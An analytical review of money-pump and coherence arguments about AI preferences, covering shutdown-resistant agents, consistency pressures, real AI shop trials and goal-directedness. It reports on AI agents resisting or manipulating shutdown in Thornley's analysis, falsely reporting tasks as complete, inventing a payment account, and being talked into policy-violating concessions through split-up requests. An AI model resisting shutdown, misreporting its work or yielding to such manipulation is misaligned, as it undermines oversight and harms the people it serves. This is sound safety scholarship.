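1. The agent is indifferent between (0, 0) and a lottery that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4) with equal chances. This follows by independence, because the lottery is a mixture of a fair gamble in apples and a fair gamble in oranges.
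2. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Both changes add four of a fruit and take nothing away, so by independence the agent prefers the new lottery to (0, 0).
3. The new lottery contains an even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4), which is worth the same to the agent as (−2, 4). It also contains an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4), which is worth the same as (4, −2).
4. By independence, the agent therefore prefers an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) to (0, 0). It prefers neither outcome to (0, 0), so it violates Negative Dominance.

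Lederman keeps Negative Dominance, weakens independence, and shows that the resulting theory is consistent. An agent that refused the contract for his reason would therefore violate two of the four axioms. Gustafsson's pump for independence wouldn't necessarily work against this agent, because it relies on completeness to rule out gaps between mixed lotteries.

A stronger principle that let the owner choose either of two options whenever she can't rank their outcomes, whatever happens, would be too permissive. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, she can't rank the contents of the left box against the contents of the right. But the left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the right box, plus a dollar, and *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete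 Preferences*, by Francis and Gustafsson, argues that she must prefer it. Negative Dominance allows this preference, because the left box might contain the egg and a dollar, which she prefers to the egg alone.

Negative Dominance also protects an agent less when its choices add up. If the agent knows it will get both fruit offers, one after the other, refusing both means giving up a certain gain of two apples and two oranges. So an agent that makes many small choices has a stronger reason to trade across its preference gaps than one that makes a single large choice.

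### Agents that don't mind when they are shut down

The shutdown problem is how to build a capable agent that won't resist when people try to turn it off. Agents can have a reason to resist because most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) presents a theorem to show why the problem is hard, and proposes solving it by training agents to have incomplete preferences.

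An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between a short life and a long one only if it considers them exactly equal. Any small improvement to the long life will then give it a reason to prevent shutdown, and any small improvement to the short life a reason to cause shutdown. An agent that notices enough differences to be useful will therefore nearly always want to influence whether it is shut down.

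Thornley proposes that the agent have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. For example, it might prefer one life of a hundred steps to another because the first leaves more money in its user's bank account. But it would have no preference between any life of a hundred steps and any life of two hundred, however much money was at stake. These gaps are much wider than the owner's, which $100 would close. Petersen's limit on trammelling applies to them because the lives fall into groups by length, with no preferences between groups.

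The gaps aren't enough on their own to stop an agent from interfering with its shutdown button. An agent with one utility function for short lives and another for long lives could make the same kind of contract as the apple and orange subagents. It might press the button itself when a short life would go unusually well, and block the button when a long life would. The critic raised this possibility in the discussion of Petersen's article, and Petersen agreed that the agent must meet further conditions.

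Thornley adds that the agent should act as if it were certain it can't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. It would still try to make its life go well at each possible length, but it wouldn't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. This condition rules out the contract directly. It is also easier to defend for lengths of life than for fruit, because an agent's life has only one length, so gains in short lives and gains in long lives never add up to a single better outcome.

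Standard training doesn't reliably produce such gaps in preference. A reinforcement learning system learns from numerical rewards. If it can always tell what situation it is in, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness, so it may learn to make the same choice every time. An agent that does this has complete preferences in the behavioural sense. Thornley's method keeps the agent from always knowing its situation and gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length.

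A small example shows why this leads to random choice. Suppose an agent plays twice and can't remember the first game when it plays the second. In each game, it chooses a short or a long life and achieves its goal. It earns 1 in the first game, and 1 in the second if it picks a different length, but only 0.5 if it picks the same length again. If it chooses the long life with probability *q* each time, its expected total is

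2 − 0.5 × [*q*² + (1 − *q*)²]

Always choosing the long life earns 1.5. The best it can do is to set *q* at one half, which earns 1.75.

Thornley and colleagues (2025) tested the method on simple reinforcement-learning agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* and found that it worked well. This is evidence that training can produce the behaviour Thornley uses to define a gap. It is much weaker evidence that a more capable agent would refuse to give anything up for a longer life. An agent can choose at random between a shorter and a longer life when neither requires giving anything up, and still interfere when it has something to gain, as the contract between the subagents shows.

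Even an agent that met all of Thornley's conditions could be dangerous. It might build a drone to remove a person who was obstructing its factory but not threatening to shut it down. Thornley accepts this, but expects that the agent would usually act openly, because hiding takes resources, and that people who noticed would turn it off. The agent might also create other agents that do resist shutdown. Thornley replies that it could most easily make exact copies of itself, which would share its preference gaps, and that it wouldn't spend resources hiding the agents it created in order to avoid an earlier shutdown.

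Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, want AI systems that learn what people want to allow for gaps in human preferences. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, without letting those people say that they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow, which makes her look irrational in the training data. For the shutdown problem, however, they propose that the machine should give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over its other tasks. This violates continuity instead of completeness, so the machine's designers would have to decide, as Barrington did, what it should do about very small risks of disobeying the instruction.

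## Whether AI systems will be pushed to avoid exploitation

Even where a money pump works, the forecast depends on a process that finds and removes the faulty preferences. The second premise of the exploitability argument assumes that such a process will exist.

### The pressure towards consistency

Bales states the case for this premise in terms of optimisation power, the work and resources that go into making a system capable. Developers will put great effort into improving their systems, and they and their customers will keep the most capable ones and abandon the others. AI systems will also help to improve AI, for example by producing training data or discovering better training methods. If sure losses make a system less competent, this work should tend to remove them.

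Omohundro expected AI systems to find and repair their own faults. Bales isn't convinced that they will, but his version of the argument doesn't depend on this. If a company sees its purchasing agent pay three fees and end up with its original supplier, the company can retrain or replace the agent, whatever the agent prefers.

The pressure could also be greater for machines than for people. A trick that takes a penny from one person isn't worth a swindler's time, but the same trick might work on every copy of a popular model. Bales adds that one AI system might get hold of another's source code, which could make some kinds of exploitation easier.

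Yudkowsky's weaker claim, that a sufficiently capable machine will look consistent to people, requires less of this pressure. A strong chess program sometimes plays a move that isn't the best one, but a novice can't identify the mistake, because that would require knowing a better move. Similarly, anyone who can see that a machine is wasting money can see how it could do better. A process that is much better than people at improving the machine should already have found that improvement.

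The claim applies only in areas where a system has improved enough. A system might be better than any mathematician at proofs and still make purchases that an ordinary shopper would recognise as foolish.

### Which way an inconsistent agent would change

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has asked whether an inconsistent agent has any reason of its own to become consistent. The fruit buyer ends up three pennies poorer, but considered every trade an improvement and could say that the pennies paid for three improvements. Grace asks why the buyer should become consistent because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

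In another of Grace's examples, an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It is willing to trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, losing a dollar, but it is just as willing to make both trades in reverse and gain a dollar. By repeating these trades, it could end up with almost any amount of money, so it is in effect indifferent between all those amounts. If it also values everything else in dollars, it is in effect indifferent between everything. It could then judge that becoming more consistent would be an improvement, or equally that becoming less consistent would be. Grace isn't sure that every inconsistent agent is in this position. She notes that people seem to become more consistent over time, and asks for an explanation that would also apply to AI.

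Developers provide part of the push to avoid exploitation. A company measures its AI system's losses in money, and it can retrain a system that loses money even if the system has no reason to want the change. But retraining pushes the system towards consistency only where somebody is measuring the losses.

An AI system that designs its own successor doesn't have this outside standard. Bales imagines a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give its successor transitive preferences, it has to change at least one of these. Whichever one it reverses, the successor will pay for a swap that the original system considers a change for the worse:

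| Preference reversed | Successor's ranking, best first | Swap the successor will pay for | What the original prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | C for A | C |
| A over B | B, C, A | A for B | A |
| B over C | C, A, B | B for C | B |

The original could make its successor indifferent between all three options. The successor would then not pay for any of these swaps, but it would also have no reason to make any swap the original wanted.

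The argument assumes that the original cares about what happens in the world, regardless of which system causes it. Even if it does, keeping the cycle is risky because someone might pump the successor. The original has to compare that risk with the losses in the table. Keeping the cycle may be better by the original's standards if the successor will usually face the options two at a time and will rarely meet a trader who offers all three in turn.

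### What immunity is worth

Bales thinks that the drawbacks of making a system fully immune to money pumps would probably outweigh the benefits. To operate a money pump, somebody has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them and be able to supply the goods. If the system has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Even without an exploiter, choices might happen to arise in a harmful order, as in Rabinowicz's example of the missed bonus, but this is a reason to remove only the faults that are likely to come up in that way.

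Immunity in this sense also leaves an agent open to other kinds of exploitation. Fraudsters profit by giving people false information, and investors profit by knowing more than the people they trade with. Employers and governments can use economic power or threats. These methods work even on an agent that satisfies all four axioms, so a swindler who can't exploit a system's preferences can use one of them instead. Developers might therefore save the system more money by spending the same effort on teaching it to understand the stock market.

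Consistency also takes computation. If a system describes the world in enough detail, maximising expected utility exactly becomes intractable, meaning that it would take impractically long. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion ways, and a hundred in about 10³⁰. Some researchers conclude that no machine can even act *as if* it maximises expected utility, because a machine that always made the right choice would have solved the intractable problem by some means.

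Bales thinks this conclusion goes too far. A machine could use a coarser description of the world that misses some details. It could also use a method that only approximates the best choice, or choose well only in the situations it is most likely to face.

Some of the axioms are much easier to satisfy than others. If a program gives each option a fixed score and picks the highest, its preferences are complete and transitive, however crude the scores are. Making the score of every lottery equal its expected utility is harder. A developer might therefore get transitivity with almost no extra effort, because scoring is a convenient way to build a system that chooses. In that case the forecast would be right about transitivity, but the threat of exploitation would have contributed little to that result. A language model that answers in words needn't score its options, and only tests can show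 how consistent its choices are.

Greater intelligence might even make preferences less consistent. Bales cites evidence that many non-human animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while people violate them in various ways. Bales treats this as a reason for doubt, not as conclusive. The evidence is hard to apply to machines, because the animals' choices may be more consistent only because they are simpler. An animal that always takes the larger piece of food only has to compare sizes. A person who also considers taste, health, price and how the farmer treats his workers can be inconsistent in more ways, and will find the inconsistencies harder to notice.

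### A board that votes in circles

Companies face strong competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. In Bales's example, the board's members are Alice, Bob and Carol. Suppose they are choosing between three office buildings:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

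As with the laptop buyer who compared three criteria, each ranking is transitive, but the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

A landlord who owned all three buildings could charge the board a fee for each move as it went from X to Z, to Y and back to X. Each move would win the vote by two to one. In practice, the directors would remember that they had just left X, and one landlord is unlikely to own every building they are considering. A cycle also requires a particular pattern of disagreement, which would occur only one time in eighteen if each director ranked the buildings at random.

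Even without such a landlord, the cycle lets whoever sets the order of the votes choose the result. If Bob wants X, he can put Y against Z first, which Y wins, and then Y against X, which X wins. Alice or Carol could get their own favourite by using a different order. This may be unfair, but it isn't a sure loss for the company.

The board could end its cycles by letting Alice decide alone, but it would lose the other directors' judgement and perhaps their cooperation. Bales infers that the risk of exploitation isn't serious in practice, or that the benefits of majority voting outweigh it. He makes a similar point about democracies, where one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the third Z to X.

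An AI system in which several models vote on each decision closely resembles a board. Every model might have transitive preferences while the system as a whole does not, and the developer might keep the voting anyway because it catches mistakes. Boards are still an imperfect guide to AI, because law and custom restrict how a board can make decisions, and a developer has more freedom to redesign a system.

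Bales therefore rejects the premise that advanced AI will not be exploitable. He replaces it with the weaker claim that optimisation will push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations that they are likely to encounter and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. The strength of this push will depend partly on how much inconsistent agents lose in real markets, which economists have studied in people.

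### Inconsistent traders and competitive markets

Economists have used money pumps to make a similar forecast about consumers. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) describes two versions. In one, people with pumpable preferences go bankrupt and so play no important role in the economy. In the other, people rarely make self-impoverishing trades, so the preferences that would lead to them must be rare too. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) proves a theorem that undermines both.

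Laibson illustrates the theorem with a consumer who has three units to consume on day one, two on day two and one on day three. On day one, she prefers whichever plan gives the higher value of

*c*₁ × √(*c*₂ × *c*₃)

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the amounts for the three days. On day two, she prefers whichever gives the higher value of

*c*₂ × √*c*₃

So on day one she cares equally about the two later days, but when day two arrives she cares more about it than about day three. She doesn't foresee this change. What happens to her depends on whether the traders she deals with have competitors:

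| Stage | One trader with a monopoly | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After trading on day one | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After trading on day two | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The monopolist's first offer and her starting plan are both worth about 4.2 to her by the first formula, so she is willing to accept the offer. On day two, she has 1.46 left for each of the two remaining days, and he offers her 1.84 for day two and 0.92 for day three in exchange. Both options are worth about 1.76 by the second formula, so she accepts again. She ends up with less on every day than in her starting plan.

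Traders who compete for her business have to offer her better prices. At those prices, she gives up half a unit on day two for half a unit on day three, and trades it back at the same price the next day. Her preferences are as inconsistent as before, but she has lost nothing.

Laibson and Yariv proved that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. This holds whatever consumers believe about their own future choices, as long as their preferences are separable over time, meaning that how much they value consumption on one day doesn't depend on consumption on another. Competition may therefore protect traders with inconsistent preferences instead of eliminating them, so we can't infer that everyone's preferences are consistent just because nobody in a market is losing money to a pump.

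This protection has limits. In another of Laibson's examples, someone thinks eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. In a competitive market, they pay the same price as everyone else. But if they think only one farm's apples will save them, and the farmer knows it, the mistake will be expensive. An AI agent that depended on a single supplier would be in the same position.

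Even the monopolist can't profit from the consumer in the three-day example if she foresees how her preferences will change. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) also considered markets with transaction costs and found that money-losing series of trades are plausible there only if people are wrong about their own future behaviour. A developer could therefore protect an AI system by improving its predictions of its own choices, without changing its preferences.

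Competitive trading can still leave the consumer worse off by the standards of all three days, even though no trader has pumped her. If she starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5), trading again takes her to (3, 2, 1). The value of her plan falls from 4.33 to 4.24 by the day-one formula and from 2.45 to 2 by the day-two formula, and on day three she has less.

The theorem covers preferences that change over time, but the fruit buyer's preferences are cyclic at each moment. Competing fruit sellers would presumably undercut one another's fees too, but the buyer might still waste time repeating the same trades.

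### How much a trader could take from ordinary shoppers

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) used supermarket records to calculate how much money a trader could extract from real households. A small example shows how their measure works. In January, cereal costs $4 a box and eggs cost $2. A household buys four boxes of cereal and two of eggs, for $20. In February, cereal costs $2 and eggs cost $4, and the household buys two boxes of cereal and four of eggs, again for $20. Each month, it could have bought the other month's basket for $16.

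A trader who knew this could buy January's basket at February's prices for $16 and sell it to the household at January's prices for $20. He could also buy February's basket at January's prices and sell it at February's prices. His total profit would be $8, or 20% of the $40 that the household spent. Echenique and his co-authors call this percentage the money pump index. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) likewise treats the amount a trader could pump from a consumer as a useful measure of how far the consumer departs from maximising utility.

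The records covered food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. Echenique and colleagues grouped each household's purchases into 26 four-week baskets and compared them. They found at least one inconsistency in 396 households. The index averaged about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 of the average $213 spent per month. Only a few households had a median index above 10%.

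Even these inconsistencies may partly reflect errors in the price data, because the calculation used shelf prices and some shoppers had coupons. The researchers tested whether price errors of this size could explain the violations, and couldn't reject that explanation for any of them. Their test is biased towards this result, but they had to assume errors a fifth as large before it rejected the explanation in about 5% of cases.

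They also simulated households that divided their spending at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households failed the test, far fewer than among the real ones. So an agent can look consistent in data like these without having orderly preferences, and an AI system whose purchases passed the test wouldn't thereby be shown to maximise a utility function.

Echenique and colleagues measured how much a trader could take from shoppers, but they call this trader a fictional character. To collect the $12.80, he would have to learn a household's habits, store its groceries until prices changed and persuade it to buy from him. These shoppers were under little pressure to change. An AI system that did the buying for a large company might be under more, because 6% of its spending could be a large sum.

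The study also bears on whether a system could find its own faults. With 26 baskets, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so the researchers checked only cycles of up to four baskets. In a comment on the study, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the mean and median index are computationally hard to calculate. Checking whether any inconsistency exists is much faster. An AI system that inspected its past choices might therefore quickly discover that they were inconsistent, but have trouble working out how much money it could lose as a result. Omohundro expected a system to make a repair only if it was worthwhile, and the system would need to know the potential loss to decide that.

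### How AI agents have lost money

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. It was told to make a profit, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that it lost money.

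Several of the agent's mistakes came from poor judgement. It quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that was available online for $15, it only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. None of these mistakes required a fault in its preferences, because an agent that wants only profit can still lose money if it doesn't know what its goods cost.

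The agent also lost money when customers persuaded it to lower its prices. It handed out many discount codes and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic suspected that the agent's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, the agent may have had a fairly consistent preference for pleasing customers over making money. That preference is a serious fault in a shopkeeper told to make a profit, but it isn't cyclic.

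The agent was also easy to deceive. When Anthropic later let the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop in its newsroom, a reporter told the agent that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging. All the prices then dropped to zero, according to the newspaper's account, as quoted by the data-visualisation site FlowingData. Satisfying the axioms wouldn't have guaranteed protection, because an expected-utility maximiser that believed the rule was real might have obeyed it too.

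*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) also covers persuasion and deception, with a benchmark that tests whether customers can talk AI service agents into concessions that company policy forbids. Zhang ran 100 scripted attacks, across ten kinds of customer service, on five models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2. Two models scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. Airline support was the easiest target, and DeepSeek was the most vulnerable model overall. The most reliable attacks split a forbidden request into parts that looked harmless.

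GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored the replies and were also among the models tested, which could have biased the comparison between models. The agents had no access to tools or accounts, so the benchmark measured their willingness to make concessions rather than actual financial losses. Zhang scored only one reply to each attack, which can't reveal cyclic preferences because a cycle requires at least three choices.

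### Episodes that look more like inconsistency

One episode in the office shop resembles the change of mind in Laibson's example. An employee asked why Anthropic staff got a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. The agent announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Its preference may have changed when a customer was asking for a discount. Or it may have lost track of its decision. The full history of the shop was too long for the model to process at once, so the agent relied on notes, and Anthropic names learning and memory among the agent's main difficulties.

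The second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the trial, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and added another AI agent as chief executive. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which lost the shop the full price of an item. If the agents refused a customer a small discount and then gave the same customer a full refund for no better reason, their choices would be hard to reconcile with any stable concern for profit. The totals don't show whether this happened, because a refund for a faulty item may be sensible.

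One of the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is about AI agents that wasted computing resources in loops. The agents in the study ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with them and trying to make them fail.

An AI agent may loop because its preferences are cyclic, like those of Omohundro's driver going round in circles, but it may also loop because it has no rule for when to stop or can't detect that it has finished. To show that cyclic preferences caused the loop, we would need evidence that the agent preferred each state in it to the one before. One way to test this is to offer the agent the same states in pairs.

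Other failures in the study seem to have simpler explanations. One agent tried to protect a secret by disabling its own email program, but didn't properly check that the secret was gone. It gave up something useful and may have got nothing in return, which fits Omohundro's definition of exploitation if the agent valued its email. It probably did this because it had a false belief about what disabling the program would achieve. Shapira and colleagues also found agents reporting that they had completed tasks when they hadn't, and thought the agents couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond their ability.

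### What the developers repaired

Anthropic's response to the shop's losses illustrates the pressure on developers. For the second phase, it gave the agent a record of each item's cost, better tools for searching the web and tracking customers, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. It also instructed the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic thought the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive, and considered the compulsory checks one of the most effective changes.

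We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new tools, how much from the newer models, and how much from employees growing tired of asking for discounts. Still, the trial supports the claim that developers will work to reduce losses they can see. It also fits Bales's point about competing uses of that effort, because Anthropic improved the agent's information and procedures without trying to make its preferences satisfy any axiom.

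The shop remained easy to manipulate in the second phase. The two agents were ready to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, until an employee told them that American law bans such contracts. A staff member convinced the shopkeeping agent, without any evidence, that part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Anthropic again suspected that training the models to be helpful had caused many of the problems.

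These trials didn't test for cyclic preferences, since nobody systematically offered the agents a circle of trades with a fee for each one. But the employees and reporters had little need of a money pump, because they could get free goods with a friendly request or a false claim. That may change as developers make their agents harder to persuade and deceive. Swindlers would then have more reason to look for faults in the agents' preferences, which would give developers more reason to remove them.

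## From a utility function to goals

Suppose developers remove every fault that a trader could exploit, and some future AI system acts exactly as if it maximises expected utility. The third premise of the exploitability argument is that knowing this would tell us something useful about what the system will do. Omohundro's predictions, such as that a chess program will try to keep itself running, were about goal-directed systems, which steer the world towards certain outcomes across many circumstances. Shah (2018) argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that a system can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed.

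### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Consider a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let a history be everything that happens while the robot is running, including each twitch, and let *H* be the history that the robot in fact produces. Now define a utility function:

*u*(*H*) = 1, and *u*(*h*) = 0 for every other history *h*

In a world without chance events, each course of action produces exactly one history. The robot's twitching produces *H*, which has utility 1, and any other course of action would produce a history with utility 0. So the robot maximises utility. The proof doesn't depend on the twitching, so we can construct a function like this for any system, whatever it does.

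A small change extends the proof to worlds with chance events. Shah assigns utility to each action, with *U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the robot would do after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. Over a thousand steps, the robot scores 1,000 however the chance events turn out, and a system with any chance of acting differently at some step scores less on average. If the robot picks its twitches at random, we can instead give every history the same utility, so that no other behaviour would score higher.

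Shah explains how this can be true even though people plainly violate the axioms. Most of the axioms are about lotteries, and without chance they require only transitivity. If all we see is an agent picking one history, we can always rank that history above the rest. The same approach works for the owner of the Fabergé egg. No utility function over just eggs, albums and dollars fits her choices, but one does if it can also depend on when she made each choice and what she had turned down before.

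It works on the fruit buyer too, if we date the goods. Suppose the buyer has an apple at nine o'clock and gets the three offers at ten, eleven and noon, and that a refusal ends the trading. There are then four possible histories:

| Trades | What the buyer has | Pennies spent | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Apple all day | 0 | 0 |
| One | Apple, then quince from ten | 1 | 1 |
| Two | Apple, quince, then pear from eleven | 2 | 2 |
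| Three | Apple, quince, pear, then apple from noon | 3 | 3 |

At each offer the buyer prefers the history with one more trade, and the utilities in the last column fit these preferences. The preferences form a cycle only if the apple at noon counts as the same thing as the apple at nine. The buyer has lost something only if they would rather have kept the apple all day than have had all three fruits in turn and spent three pennies. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the same point with a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the tourist, who wanted to visit Paris and come back.

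In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky accepts that someone may prefer some particular apples to others. He claims only that once they have stated all their preferences, they should trade consistently with them. This works as advice because people usually know whether they care which apple they get. Someone forecasting an AI system's behaviour doesn't know which differences the system cares about, so they can't tell whether a system that pays to end up where it started is being exploited or values the sequence of trades itself.

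### Intelligence without goals

Shah's other examples of aimless systems are an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A" and an agent that follows a plan generated at random. Like the robot, both maximise some utility function, and there is no particular way to exploit them. It is even hard to say what exploiting them would mean, because they don't seem to want anything.

Shah also answers the objection that these systems are stupid, while the forecast is about intelligent ones. He argues that a system could predict the world very accurately, and know how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, without using any of this knowledge to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from the axioms. He disputes the inference from intelligence alone to goals, and treats the claim that people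 are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate argument.

The difference affects how much we should worry about mistakes in an AI system's utility function. A mistake is dangerous when the function is wrong about something general, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, and functions of that kind belong to systems with goals. Other mistakes can be harmless. Shah imagines a function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe. Nothing terrible follows from this, so the common argument that even a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe doesn't apply to every utility function.

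### Momentary states and whole histories

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined the dispute between Shah and Yudkowsky in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He pointed out that the axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single time, among outcomes only one of which will happen. The forecast, however, is about what we will see an agent do over months or years. To get from the axioms to the forecast, we have to decide what counts as an outcome.

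Ngo tried two definitions. On the first, an outcome is the state of the whole world at one instant. An agent is coherent if we can give every state *s* a fixed value *r*(*s*) such that the agent always takes the action with the best prospects, where the prospects of a state are

*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + the expected *V* of the next state, if the agent acts as well as it can

On the second definition, an outcome is an entire history of the world.

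His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are histories, we learn only that the traveller likes this round trip. If outcomes are states, the traveller is incoherent, because they have spent $150 to get back to a state they could have stayed in for free. So the axioms rule out some behaviour only if outcomes are defined as states.

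However, Ngo knows of no theorem that requires an agent to care about states rather than histories, and many ordinary goals don't fit the first definition. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, but records get lost or forged, so the state of the world at any one moment might not show whether this has happened. A musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises also care about how a state came about.

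Even the first definition does not cover the traveller if we apply it strictly. They return to San Francisco older and with memories of the journey, so they are not in the same state as when they left. If someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, we call them inconsistent because we ignore their memory of refusing, but no axiom requires an agent to ignore it.

Ngo concluded that the forecast has content only if we describe outcomes by the features that people consider important and leave out those that extend over time. He thought it would then be better to drop formal coherence and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the general argument.

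We can test whether a system distinguishes between outcomes in the same way we do, so giving up may be premature. For example, a company that uses an AI system to buy steel cares about the grade, price and delivery date. It can offer the system the same steel by different routes, or in a different order, and see whether the system's choices change. If they don't, the company has good evidence that the system treats these offers as the same outcome, and a cycle in the system's purchases would be a real fault. But this evidence covers only the goods and circumstances the company tested.

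### Systems that already want something

Grace thinks that many readers have taken too much from Shah's argument. Shah showed that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour. But coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others, and forecasts depend on those likelihoods.

She also argues that an agent can look coherent without being coherent. Suppose an AI assistant offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could make these choices look coherent by saying that the assistant enjoys agreeing with salespeople. But suppose the assistant's internal workings make it want its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weigh these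 differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money that it wants to save, so it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it.

This assumes that preferences are something inside the system, separate from its behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are chatting happily. The other couple are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are behaving the same way, but the second is much more likely to drive off once the couple have settled their argument.

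If a system does become more coherent, Grace expects it to end up with a tidier version of what it wanted before. A system that treats a red ball as worth anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, than to start wanting one exact sequence of purchases or something unrelated to balls. A fixed rate makes it better at getting balls because it wastes fewer in trades. Grace makes a similar point about a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans. Much of the executives' work goes into undoing what the last one did, even if they never try to thwart one another.

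An agent that always values a red ball at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days is consistent, and it has no internal reason to change. Its owner might still object. If she would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and her agent buys one for $15 on Tuesday, the two of them together have done worse than they could have.

Grace is guessing at the direction of this pressure and doesn't claim to know how strong it is. She notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument also assumes a system that already has rough goals. AI Impacts acknowledges that a system may face no such pressure if it has no preferences that its choices could thwart. So Grace has a good answer to anyone who infers from Shah that coherence is irrelevant, but she doesn't show where the first rough goals come from.

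Repairs also might not sharpen those goals. The assistant's developer might add a rule against changing a membership twice in one conversation, which would stop the loss without making the assistant more goal-directed. To support Grace's guess, we would need to see that systems trained out of some of their inconsistencies also pursue their goals more steadily in situations the training didn't cover.

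### Which utility functions are likely

The twitching robot's utility function would take a very long time to write down because it has to specify the right twitch for every possible history, whereas "the number of chess games won" is short. One reply to Shah is therefore that real systems will have simple utility functions, which usually amount to goals. Shah accepts this for a system that stores its utility function explicitly, since anything a machine stores must be fairly simple.

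The exploitability argument shows only that we can describe a system as maximising something, not that the system stores a utility function. A system can also have a simple utility function without having a goal in the world. For example, the agent that prefers actions whose names begin with "A" has one of the shortest possible utility functions. The reply therefore needs evidence that training favours systems whose behaviour a short utility function describes, and that this function ranks the results of actions rather than the actions themselves.

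We could instead get definite predictions by assuming that the system cares only about resources or other measurable features of the world. If Yudkowsky's hospital administrator cares only about how many lives he saves, we can predict from his past purchases which expensive machines he will turn down, but if he might also care about which machine he buys on which day, we can't use them to predict his next purchase. We can easily test part of this assumption by checking whether a system's choices stay the same when only the supposedly irrelevant details change. The assumption is harder to justify for systems that nobody has built yet.

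Yudkowsky's more ambitious answer is that the theorems describe what competent planning consists of. Suppose a system trades five apples on Monday for something that it trades for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. It ends up one apple short because one part of its work has undone another. Training that removes such waste makes the parts of the system's plans work together, and he compares the result to the light in a laser. On this view, real planners approximate an ideal that utility theory describes, and they succeed to the extent that they resemble it. The twitching robot is then not a counterexample, because it formally satisfies the axioms but doesn't accomplish anything.

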